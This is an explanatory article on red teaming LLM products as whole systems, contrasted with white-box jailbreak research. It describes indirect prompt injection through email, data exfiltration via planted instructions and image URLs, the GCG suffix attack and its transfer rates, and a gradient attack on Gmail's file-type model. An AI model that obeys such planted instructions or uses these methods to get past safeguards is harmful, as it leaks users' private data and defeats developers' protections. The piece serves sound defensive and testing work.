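# Red teaming LLM products as whole systems, and how it differs from white-box jailbreak research

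## Models, products and systems, and what a red team does

Red teaming means testing something by acting as its attacker. Testers of software built on a large language model (a neural network that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next) try to make the software leak private data, take unauthorised actions or produce content that its makers forbid. They report how they did it so that the makers can fix the fault. Some testers instead act as ordinary users who run into a failure without meaning any harm. Companies red team a product before release and again afterwards, because the product keeps changing.

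Much of the published research under the same name has a narrower object. Researchers look for inputs that get a language model to answer requests it has learned to refuse, and they often study the network by itself, without the software that surrounds it in use. To see how far the two kinds of work overlap, one has to be exact about what the testers are testing. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, a position paper from the company Scale AI, separate the following:

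- A **model** is the trained neural network alone.
- A **product** is an application that puts a model to a particular use, through an interface for people or for other programs (an API).
- A **system** is a product, or several, together with the setting in which it runs: infrastructure, monitoring, engineering staff, users and whatever else in the outside world affects it.

Sometimes the model and the product are nearly the same, as when a company sells direct access to a video model. But a financial analysis tool built on a general-purpose model is very different from that model.

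The distinction matters because the same model can carry different risks in different products. Suppose one developer uses a model to help novelists work out their plots, and another uses it to teach children mathematics. If a user asks each product for a graphic murder scene and both comply, the novelist's aid has worked as intended but the maths tutor has failed, even though the weights are identical and the text may be too. A test of the model alone can show that it will write the scene, but whether that is a fault depends on the product's specification, meaning its developer's account of what it should and should not do. Wang and colleagues therefore want red teams to start from that specification rather than from a general idea of harm.

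Tools, the functions that a model can call to do things such as send email or run code, add another kind of risk. In an example from Wang and colleagues, generating a sensitive image and saving it locally may be safe, and a tool that sends email has many safe uses, but emailing that image to the wrong person does harm. Harm can also depend on the wider system in which a product is used. For example, the same assistant can save a password in a browser harmlessly on a personal computer, but doing so on a public one is reckless.

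The field has no agreed meanings for "model", "product" and "system". *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sorts what Microsoft's red team has tested into "models" and "systems", but most of those systems are what Wang and colleagues would call products. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) distinguishes "micro-level" from "macro-level" work, and the macro level covers everything from the first decision to build something to its retirement. Anyone who reads that a red team tested "the system" should check whether that included the accounts, the monitoring and the staff who answer the alarms.

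### An email assistant and its parts

Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate their method with an assistant that summarises a user's email. If such an assistant can also search the mailbox and send replies, it is an agent, a product in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the request passes through or depends on the parts below. The last column lists both those who can change each part and those who can only add their own text to it.

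| Part | What it does | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Tell the model its task and its limits, ahead of every request | The product's developer; in some products, the customer's administrator |
| User request | Gives the question or command of the moment | The user, or anyone who has got into the user's account |
| Mail retrieval | Picks messages and attachments and adds their text to the model's input | The developer writes the selection rules; anyone who has the user's address can write the messages |
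| Model | Turns the combined text into a summary or a call to a tool | The model's developer, through training; nobody during ordinary use |
| Input and output filters | Check text on its way into and out of the model, and block what breaks the rules | The developer or a supplier sets the rules; users and senders of mail write much of the text that passes through |
| Tools | Search the mailbox, send replies | The developer or an outside supplier writes the code and its description; the model fills in the details of each call |
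| Display | Shows the answer, with its formatting, links and images | The developer writes the code; the model supplies the content, under the influence of any text in its input |
| Logs and accounts | Record requests and actions, tie them to a person, let staff suspend that person | The software writes the records, which contain text from users and senders; staff control the accounts |

By Wang and colleagues' definitions, the first seven rows make up the product, and the model is one part of it. The wider system also includes the logs and accounts, the staff who monitor them, and the strangers who send the mail.

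A newcomer is most likely to overlook the mail retrieval row. An email account accepts text from strangers, and the assistant passes that text to the model along with the developer's instructions and the user's request. The stranger's words can then affect later parts of the system. The model may repeat a link from a message, which the display then makes clickable, or it may address a reply using something it found in an attachment. The tools row has a similar but less obvious weakness. The model chooses among tools by reading descriptions of them in ordinary language, and Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which its red team published in June 2026, includes the case of an outside supplier who hides instructions in such a description.

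### Kinds of access and kinds of attack

White-box access means access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and therefore to its internal states and gradients. Gradients show how a small change in the input would change the output. An attacker with white-box access to the email assistant's model could run a copy on a private machine and search computationally for wording that gets past its refusals, without going through a mailbox, filter or account. Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs, which anyone who signs up for the email assistant can do.

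Real attackers often have neither white-box nor black-box access. Vassilev, in 2025 slides for the US standards institute NIST, lists a "grey-box" attacker between the two, which would include someone who has learned the assistant's system instructions but lacks the weights. A stranger who emails the user has, in one respect, less than black-box access, because the stranger supplies an input but normally never sees the summary. That stranger can still open an account and practise the attack there. Security testers commonly use "white-box" differently, to mean that they know a program's design or source code. Microsoft follows this usage when it warns that an agent that reveals its tool names and instructions gives an attacker a white-box route, even though the attacker doesn't have the model's weights.

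A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. For instance, the owner of the mailbox might persuade the assistant to draft a fraudulent letter to a pensioner.

Prompt injection exploits the way an application combines text. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complains that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. His definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires that the application combine trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from someone else. He named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Prompt injection works because, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, models often struggle to distinguish system-level instructions from user data.

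In direct prompt injection, the untrusted text comes from the user, who might type a request that leads the email assistant to ignore its system instructions and recite them, or to do work the developer had ruled out. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the model will read while working for the user. In the example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction, the assistant follows it while preparing the summary, and a malicious link appears in the answer. The user asked for nothing unusual and may never have opened the email. Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA.

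Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap, and practitioners do not distinguish them carefully. Bullwinkel and colleagues use "jailbreaking" in the title of one case study but classify the technique as prompt injection. For someone fixing the product, it is more useful to ask who wrote the hostile text and who it harms. Suspending the account is sensible when a user jailbreaks the assistant, because the user is the adversary, but it would punish the victim after an indirect injection, where someone else wrote the text.

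### Red teaming, benchmarking and penetration testing

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the answers, which makes it useful for comparing several models on the same inputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already described, usually without regard to where the model will be used. A benchmark might measure how many of 500 harmful requests the email assistant's model refuses. It probably wouldn't test whether a supplier's invoice can cause this assistant to forward other people's messages, because the answer depends on the product's tools and the contents of the mailbox. A red team can start with that question. Red teaming takes far more human effort, and the number of problems found is a poor basis for ranking products because the testers chose which attacks to try.

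The two methods do inform each other. In guidance for security professionals from August 2023, Microsoft described how its red team's findings on Bing Chat, a search assistant built on OpenAI's model GPT-4, shaped the systematic measurements that followed. The company still treats them as separate jobs. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes adversarial testing by the red team and a separate, centrally managed measurement programme that runs benchmarks and automated evaluations.

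Penetration testing, which comes from computer security, looks for exploitable faults in networks, servers and code, within limits agreed with the owner. On the email assistant, testers would examine the login, the connection to the mail server and the program that opens attachments. The assistant could pass all of those checks and still follow an instruction in a well-formed, virus-free email. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that conventional vulnerabilities are usually easy to reproduce, explain and rate for severity. With a model, the same prompt can fail on the first attempt and succeed on a later one, so testers may not know how often a harmful answer would recur. They also may not know why it appeared, and they may disagree about whether it was harmful at all.

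Red teaming of AI products also considers users who are not attacking the product. Microsoft's 2023 guidance describes this as a departure from traditional security red teaming, which mostly considers malicious adversaries. For example, an ordinary user of the email assistant might ask for a reply to a colleague and get a draft that quotes a confidential message from another conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that harmful content is probably worse when it reaches an innocent user than when someone deliberately extracts it.

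These boundaries are not firm in practice. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, what organisations call AI red teaming ranges from security assessments with penetration testing to exercises that look only at the generative features, so a buyer can't learn much from the label about what the testers covered. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way of questioning a plan before anyone carried it out, and that AI companies have reduced it to looking for flaws in something already built. They want the red team to ask at the outset whether the problem needs AI at all. This is a fair point about the email assistant, where the most valuable finding might be that it doesn't need to send mail without the user's approval. But the standard is hard to meet for a tester who arrives a few weeks before release, and testing the finished product is still useful even if nobody asked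 the earlier questions.

### From war games to AI products

Majumdar and colleagues trace the name to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game used by the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as the red side. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, with teams that imitated attackers to assess classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists for similar work. After the attacks of September 2001, the practice spread through US government agencies. Beyond running isolated technical tests, security teams increasingly tried to get past locked doors and deceive employees.

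Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team first dealt with conventional security flaws and attempts to fool older machine-learning models, such as classifiers. Its work changed in February 2023, when Microsoft released Bing Chat and began to build what it calls copilots, assistants that connect a language model to other software, databases and outside sources. Microsoft tested Bing Chat at two levels. Specialists probed GPT-4 itself before product development began, and dozens of experts then spent hundreds of hours testing the whole search experience.

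As of October 2024, the team reported more than 80 operations on over 100 products since 2021. According to SC Media, a security news outlet, 45% of the targets were applications and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, so about three quarters were more than a bare model. These are the company's own counts, and an "operation" has no standard size, so they are better evidence of what the team spent its time on than of how thoroughly it tested any one product. Microsoft's report for 2026 gives more than 100 operations for 2025 alone.

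The systems that red teams test can also take more actions than before. Microsoft's June 2026 account of twelve months of tests against deployed agents highlights failures that evaluating the model alone will not reveal, such as chains of small steps that end in an action no human approved. The company also does not expect its own staff to find everything. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and a network of outside specialists who can join its tests when the in-house team lacks expertise in a language, region or technical field.

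## What white-box jailbreak research can and cannot show about a product

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known white-box jailbreak, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). For most earlier jailbreaks, people invented misleading scenarios by hand. GCG instead uses a search program that leaves the harmful request unchanged and looks for a short suffix to add after it. The suffix is made of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and need not mean anything to a human reader.

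GCG is three years old but still worth understanding. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers who propose a new defence often test it by running GCG or a similar program unchanged. A claim that a model is "robust to jailbreaks" may therefore be based on an attack of this kind.

### What GCG minimises, and why it needs gradients

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities along a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. GCG starts from a target, the opening of a reply in which the model agrees to the request and repeats it. If x is the full input and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the target, the program tries to minimise

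L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

by changing only the suffix. With natural logarithms, a target that the model would produce once in a thousand tries has a loss of 6.9, and one that it would produce half the time has a loss of 0.7.

The target covers only the opening of the answer because a harmful request has many possible answers, and the attacker wants one suffix that works for many requests. Zou and colleagues found that a model that has begun by agreeing will usually go on to comply. The target also repeats the request to keep the model on the subject, since a suffix could get a single agreeable word by asking for a joke instead.

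Finding the suffix is hard because tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't adjust one slightly as they could a pixel's brightness. With a 20-token suffix and a 32,000-token vocabulary, there are 640,000 ways to replace a single token, and trying each would take a separate run of the model. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how each replacement would change the loss. GCG uses it to keep the 256 most promising replacements at each position, which leaves 5,120. It then picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each to get the true loss, adopts the best and repeats the process.

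Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report that the method takes 500 steps of 512 queries, or about 256,000 evaluations, to produce one 20-token suffix. On the attacker's own machine, this takes only computing time. Against the email assistant, it would take 256,000 requests from accounts that staff can suspend. The method would not run there anyway, because its gradient step needs the weights and its checking step needs the probability of a chosen reply, while a chat product normally returns only finished text.

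### What researchers have learned about its reliability

In the original tests, Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B, a small model with public weights, and on 84% with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. The best earlier method also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama 2. In all these tests, the attacker had full access to the target model.

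Rates like these also depend on how the testers define success. Zou and colleagues counted a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, and allowed for human judgement in doubtful cases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list that included apologies and the word "illegal". Under that rule, nonsense can count as a success, while usable instructions count as a failure if they contain that word.

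Nasr and Carlini helped write both the original GCG paper and the later *The Attacker Moves Second*, which calls current gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommends methods that work directly on text. Small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. The automated attacks are also slow and need much adjustment, and expert humans routinely outperform them. Against image classifiers, by contrast, gradient methods needed little compute and broke defences far more effectively than any person could. Gradient attacks on language models do sometimes work very well, and one reached a 96% success rate in the same team's tests of published defences.

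A successful white-box attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. If GCG finds a working suffix for 84% of a set of requests, then such inputs exist for at least 84% of them on that model. If it finds none, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor, and a reader can't tell which from the result alone.

### Withheld weights and the fine-tuning argument

Most people who attack a commercial product can't get at its weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues give this as one reason gradient methods are often impractical, along with the computing power they need. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that outsiders could generally either query a model and see its outputs or not reach it at all. Academic studies often assumed that attackers could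 do more than they usually can, such as make more queries. But the survey also found that the conditions for all six attack types it covered do occur in practice, so strong access is uncommon but real. The survey is weak evidence about products built on a rented language model, because the organisers did not recruit people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT.

Wang and colleagues add that an attacker with the weights needed to compute gradients through a model can normally also fine-tune it, meaning continue its training on examples they choose. A few rounds are generally enough to break the refusals, and after that the attacker needs no suffix. A published model's score against GCG is therefore weak evidence of how well its refusals will hold up against someone who has downloaded it.

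An attacker without the weights cannot run a white-box jailbreak method, and one who has them can more easily fine-tune the model. This is a strong argument against white-box jailbreak research when the attacker only wants the text, but a much weaker one for indirect prompt injection. Somebody who wants a fraudulent letter can get it from a fine-tuned copy of the model. But altering a copy doesn't help somebody who wants another person's email assistant to forward private messages, because that assistant still runs on the original weights. The attacker needs an input that works on those weights unaltered, and if they are public, gradients from a private copy may help to find it.

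### Evidence that real attackers use simpler means

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, for real attacks that had used gradients and found none. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning model to detect phishing pages, websites that imitate a trusted brand to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, which human experts had to sort. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined 100 evasive pages by hand and found cropped, masked and stretched logos and similar tricks, some of them decades old.

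In a 2021 contest, teams with black-box access to a phishing detector tried to get phishing pages past it in as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Counting queries therefore leaves out people's time, which is a large part of the effort an attack takes.

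This is decent evidence that attackers prefer low-effort methods, but it can't show that none of them computes gradients. The 9,000 samples were cases where the detector was uncertain, so they would not include a gradient attack good enough to make it confidently wrong. Such an attack might never have reached an incident database either. Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than their title, and when they address whether real attackers compute gradients, they write "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their evidence is also about phishing detectors and predates most language model products. A 2026 paper on network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, still cites Apruzzese for the absence of concrete evidence of real gradient attacks. This suggests that nobody has produced a well-known counterexample since, but a citation is not a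 new search for one.

Microsoft's red team has a closer example, from a model that accepts images as well as text. The model usually refused when testers typed a request for help with something illegal, but it often complied when they overlaid the malicious instructions on an image as visible text. Image input was much more vulnerable than text input, which Bullwinkel and colleagues attributed to insufficient safety training. More training on instructions inside images would address the cause. A product could also extract the text from an image and run it through the filter it uses for typed text.

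The fault in this case was in the model itself, although exposing it required no gradients. "Model-level" therefore doesn't mean "white-box". Black-box testers can find model flaws, and a company without access to weights should still look for them. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than GCG-style suffixes, which is another reason to start a test with the handwritten ones.

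### Model flaws without product flaws, and the reverse

Suppose a tester with a private copy of the email assistant's model finds a suffix that gets it to write the fraudulent letter. In the product, that suffix comes after the developer's instructions and perhaps next to several retrieved messages, so the model receives a different input from the one the search program used. Even if the suffix still works, a user may be unable to exploit the model's flaw, because a filter may block the letter before it reaches them and they may lose their account after repeated attempts.

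In the Facebook spam detection system that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, the neural network sits behind other layers, and fooling it alone would not get spam delivered. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful at the bottom, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and comes with a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which part was responsible.

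A flaw is worth recording even when a safeguard blocks it. Wang and colleagues advise testing safeguards separately as well as together, because one strong safeguard can hide the weakness of another. If the email assistant's developer later changes its filter supplier, the suffix that was previously harmless may work.

A product can also fail when its model has broken no content rule. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which testers first used prompt injections in a language with little training data to learn the names of a product's internal functions. The testers then planted instructions in outside content so that the model wrote a script calling those functions, and running the script sent private user data out of the system. The model should not have followed the planted instructions, but the theft also depended on software that would run the script with access to private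 data. Some product flaws don't involve the model's behaviour, such as the one Microsoft's testers found in video-processing software.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that attacks aimed only at the model may not carry over to a working product, and that testers who ignore databases, filters and cloud services will miss flaws that adversaries can use. A model's refusal rate, whether high or low, therefore does not show whether the email assistant will keep the mailbox private.

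### When white-box results do bear on a product

Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a defence works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues make the same assumption for language models and also give the attacker plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how much it hinders attackers. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could defeat it in 24 hours. On this view, it doesn't matter that today's attackers prefer easy methods, because they may switch to stronger ones if a developer fixes only the weaknesses that the easy methods exploit.

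Apruzzese and colleagues instead argue from economics that any attack will succeed given enough resources, so a defender should deal with the likeliest threats first. On this view, a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still worth having. How much weight to give each view depends on how much harm a single successful attack would do. It is right to plan for the likely attacker if one bad answer would only be embarrassing, but the worst case matters more if one answer could contribute to a catastrophe or one forwarded email could ruin a customer. Even then, a white-box test shows the worst case only if its search is good, and gradient searches on language models often aren't.

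Withholding the weights also gives less protection than it seems to, because attacks can transfer between models. An attacker can optimise a prompt suffix on a model whose weights are public, then try it on the target. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on versions of Vicuna and Guanaco and tested them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests, counting a request as successful if any of four suffixes worked. The success rate rose from 1.8% without a suffix to 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 46.9% for GPT-4, but only from zero to 2.1% for Claude 2.

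The variation in success rates matters as much as the high rates. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models. Longer optimisation could make transfer worse, because the suffix overfitted to the surrogate. Joining several suffixes together raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to parse the input and replied with a request for clarification. When the attack failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds per request rewording the plain-language part of the prompt, and nearly all of those requests then succeeded.

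A later paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reports that a GCG suffix can transfer even when the attacker has optimised it on only one model and one request, so the original study's elaborate preparation may not be necessary. The 2023 percentages don't measure how vulnerable current models are, and they come from models in plain conversation rather than products with tools and retrieved documents. They do show that an attacker without the target's weights can sometimes use another model's. In principle, a red team can test a particular product by finding attacks on open models, running them against the product under agreed limits, and counting how many succeed.

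Model developers always have their own models' weights. Wang and colleagues accept that white-box tests can help a developer make a model more robust before offering it through a black-box interface. The developer can run hundreds of thousands of evaluations without hitting an account limit, and can fix the weaknesses it finds with further training. A company that rents the model can do neither. It can ask what tests the supplier ran, but it still has to test its own product.

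### A case where gradients mattered: Gmail's malware detector

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a white-box attack with consequences for a product in use, although the product contains no language model. Gmail scans attachments for malware. Because thorough scanning is slow, a smaller neural network called Magika helps to identify each file's type and send it to a suitable scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF may go to a scanner that doesn't recognise the danger.

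Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running the same weights at the time. An outsider could therefore compute gradients through a copy of the production model. Fine-tuning that copy would not have helped, because it would not have changed the model in Gmail. The researchers adapted GCG to alter bytes in a file instead of adding words to a prompt. They changed only bytes that could be altered without damaging the file, such as those in comments. In tests on seven common file formats, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases.

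That 90% is a rate for the model, and the whole pipeline was harder to evade. Gmail's interface blocked files with an .exe extension before Magika processed them, and files with a .pdf extension appeared to go straight to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika would have classified them. In both cases, ordinary software rules compensated for a flaw in the model. With Google's permission, the researchers then chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect, removed its extension, and successfully sent it to a second account of their own. The missing extension could stop some recipients' computers from opening the file, but it opened correctly on one version of Linux. The study therefore shows that the full attack is possible under certain conditions, but it does not give a success rate for Gmail as a whole.

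The researchers quote the slogan that real attackers don't compute gradients, but argue that this case is an exception by the slogan's own reasoning. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner is laborious, so a sensible attacker would take the easier route of misdirecting the file with a known algorithm. The researchers do not report any criminal doing this.

Their work on repairs also shows how much keeping a model's weights secret helps. If Google retrained Magika and kept the new weights private, an attacker who trained one similar model would succeed 35% of the time by changing 10 bytes, compared with 90% using the real weights. Training more of these surrogate models raised the success rate back towards the 90% white-box rate, so the researchers developed a stronger defence, which Google put into Gmail. Against this defence, a well-resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to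 succeed 20% of the time.

This result has limited bearing on language model products. Magika reads at most 1,536 bytes and chooses from a fixed list of file types, so the researchers could define a wrong answer exactly and search for it efficiently. An email assistant writes open-ended text and calls tools, and its input differs from one mailbox to the next. Still, the conditions that made gradients useful against Magika can also occur in a language model product: it may run on public weights, the attacker may want to affect a copy that somebody else controls, and the rest of the product may trust the model's decisions. A tester who finds all three has good reason to try a white-box attack.

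### Whether to harden the model or change the product

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a way to decide whether a hardened model is worth its price. Their model is about classifiers, where training for robustness usually costs some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy lost by hardening it, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c and a successful attack costs k. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and that the hardened model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. The expected costs per input are then

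normal model: c(1 − p)(1 − A) + kp

hardened model: (1 − A + z)[c(1 − p) + kp]

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, hardening is worthwhile only when it lowers accuracy by less than the original accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the hardened model must keep at least 94.05% accuracy. This calculation leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times more computation for a hardened model. They conclude that most companies should not build one and should look for measures outside the model.

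The conclusion depends heavily on k. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error and the other figures stay the same, the hardened model could lose almost 48 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. Raff and colleagues recognise this, and give fraudulent loans as a case where the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. The value of p can also change, because attackers respond to what works. A flaw that nobody exploits this month can account for a large share of inputs once someone has published it. The equations are most useful for showing a team which of its estimates the decision depends on.

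Instead of hardening the model, the developer of the email assistant could change what the assistant is allowed to do. If the user has to approve each outgoing message, an injected instruction to forward private mail can fail even when the model obeys it, provided the user notices. The model remains as susceptible to injected instructions as before, and the developer would need another measure to address false statements in summaries.

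Wang and colleagues argue more broadly for research on whole systems, because many harmful uses of a product take several exchanges and do no great damage at any single step. They argue that the product's operator can watch for a pattern, ban the user and patch a weakness before many people exploit it. They also say that filters now handle single-message jailbreaks more easily, while models trained to resist those jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation. A red team that tries only single messages against a bare model would leave both multi-message attacks and the operator's response untested.

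They make exceptions for cases where one answer could do catastrophic harm, because detecting it afterwards is too late, and for open models run privately, because no operator can ban the user. They also acknowledge the objection that testing against each developer's own specification can miss harm to society, because a developer may permit things that others would reasonably call dangerous. Their position paper does not measure how much harm monitoring prevents. Still, for someone with a few weeks to test a product, it seems right to start with what the product can do to people, and to attack the model where that helps to answer the question.

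### Which access answers which question

| Question | Access needed | Valid conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Does some input get this model to give a forbidden reply? | The weights for a gradient search; black-box access for handwritten attempts | A success proves that such an input exists for this model. A failure clears only the inputs and methods that the testers tried. |
| Can someone who holds the weights remove the refusals? | The weights, and enough computing power to fine-tune | A success shows that refusals will not restrain people who have a copy. It does not show that any input defeats the original model. |
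| Do attacks found on open models work on this product? | A surrogate's weights, and an ordinary account on the product | The result holds for those attacks on that version of the product. Other surrogates may give better attacks. |
| Does the product stop an input that defeats its model? | The complete product or a faithful copy, with records from each safeguard | The testers learn which part stopped the input. The flaw in the model remains and may matter after a change elsewhere. |
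| Can an attacker do harm without getting any forbidden text from the model? | The product with its tools, realistic test data and separate accounts for attacker and victim | A working attack proves a product flaw, however often the model refuses harmful requests. |
| Do real attackers use this method? | Incident reports and the product's own logs | Recorded cases prove use. An absence of cases may mean that nobody noticed. |
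| Is it better to harden the model or change the product? | Trials of both repairs, with estimates of attack frequency and cost | The answer holds for those estimates, and the team should revisit it when attackers change their methods. |

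## Choosing the target, the attacker and the rules of the test

Once a team knows which questions it wants to answer, it has to agree with the product's developer on what would count as a breach, which attackers it will imitate, and which machines and accounts it may touch.

### From a specification to a testable breach

According to Wang and colleagues, a product's safety specification should start from the underlying model's specification and add rules that follow from the product's tools, users, setting and applicable regulations. For example, the model's supplier may forbid it to write malware but is unlikely to have a rule about which of a user's correspondents may read which message, so the developer of the email assistant needs to add one.

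A rule such as "the assistant protects users' privacy" is too vague to test. Wang and colleagues want testers to have a specific goal, a clearly defined task and a way to measure success. The developer could narrow the privacy rule so that nothing from one correspondent's messages may go to another person unless the user has approved it. The testers could then put an invented account number in a message from one test correspondent and look for it in mail that reaches another. If the number arrives and there is no record of approval, the assistant has broken the rule. A number is easier to search for than a sentence, which the model might paraphrase.

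Success is often a matter of degree, and Wang and colleagues note that researchers have moved from searching replies for keywords to grading them against a written rubric. For the email assistant, the mildest grade might go to a draft that contains the account number but that the user sees before sending. A message sent to a colleague without approval would be worse, and one sent to a stranger worse still. Writing these grades before the test helps, because afterwards the developer has a reason to argue for the milder one.

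Many products have no specification. Wang and colleagues advise testers to infer a plausible one from common industry practice or the developer's stated goals, even if it is hypothetical. For the email assistant, testers could draft a dozen rules from its privacy notice and sales pages, then ask the developer to correct them. Majumdar and colleagues suggest asking what the system must never be allowed to do, because the answers often reveal unstated assumptions. If outside researchers get no reply, they should publish the rules as their own so that readers can dispute the rules.

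A written specification can also have gaps. Wang and colleagues give the example of a product that has no clear policy on hate speech and refuses some instances but amplifies others. They want testers to look for harm beyond the specification, including threats that did not exist when the developer wrote it. A team should therefore reserve some time for failures that break no written rule.

### Working back from harm

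Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing what to test by starting from the harm that could follow, then working back to the ways an adversary could cause it. In their experience, this is more likely to produce findings tied to real risks than starting from a favourite attack. Suppose the harm is that a competitor learns what the user of the email assistant is prepared to pay for a company. There are several ways this could happen:

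- The competitor sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant replies with the private figures.
- Hidden instructions get the assistant to put the figures into the address of an image, and the user's browser sends them out when it requests that image.
- The competitor steals the user's password, logs in and asks the assistant for a summary.
- An outside supplier's search tool copies the user's queries and results to a server that the competitor can read.

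Only the first two involve prompt injection, so a team that began by collecting injections could miss the others. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a position paper written mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) criticise AI red teams for ignoring easier routes to the same end. One example is jailbreak studies that do not consider whether an attacker could find the forbidden text with a web search. By the same reasoning, the stolen password is a lower priority, because a thief who has it can read the mailbox without the assistant, which only makes the search quicker.

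The model's capabilities also limit which attacks are worth trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions written in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model may decode and follow them, but a small one may not understand them, so trying them on it would probably waste time. In their tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. A developer who moves the email assistant to a more capable model should therefore repeat attacks that failed on the old one.

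CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that an automation framework can't help a team decide what kinds of failure to test for. Working back from harm has a similar limit, because the team can only start from harms it has thought of.

### Deciding what the attacker knows and can spend

Wang and colleagues list questions to answer when building a threat model, including who is hostile, what they want, how many there are, whether they know which model they face and whether they can query it repeatedly. Sinha and colleagues recommend building attacker profiles from threat intelligence and the system's own records, and updating them often. A new product has no records of attacks, but the company staff who handle phishing can describe the people who already send phishing messages to the company's users.

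Wang and colleagues say that a realistic test should assume an attacker with black-box access can make only a limited number of queries, because the developer can patch the product or ban the user. How much a ban matters depends on how hard it is to open a new account. If signing up requires a company contract, one ban may end the attack. Suppose instead that an attacker can keep three accounts open on the email assistant and send 50 requests a day from each without attracting attention. That allows 1,050 attempts in a week. At that rate, a search that needed 256,000 attempts, as GCG does for one suffix, would take nearly five years.

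If a stranger practices an attack on their own account, a ban can interrupt the practice but doesn't stop them from emailing the victim. The test plan should therefore count practice attempts separately from messages sent to the victim, which a spam filter may limit.

Testers rarely match the attacker exactly. Wang and colleagues ask them to report how they differ from the attacker in resources, skill and motivation, and how the test environment differs from the real one. Testers sometimes have good reason to create a difference deliberately. To save time, a team with two weeks might ask for the assistant's system instructions at the start, although an outsider would have to extract them. The testers should then report which attacks depended on that help.

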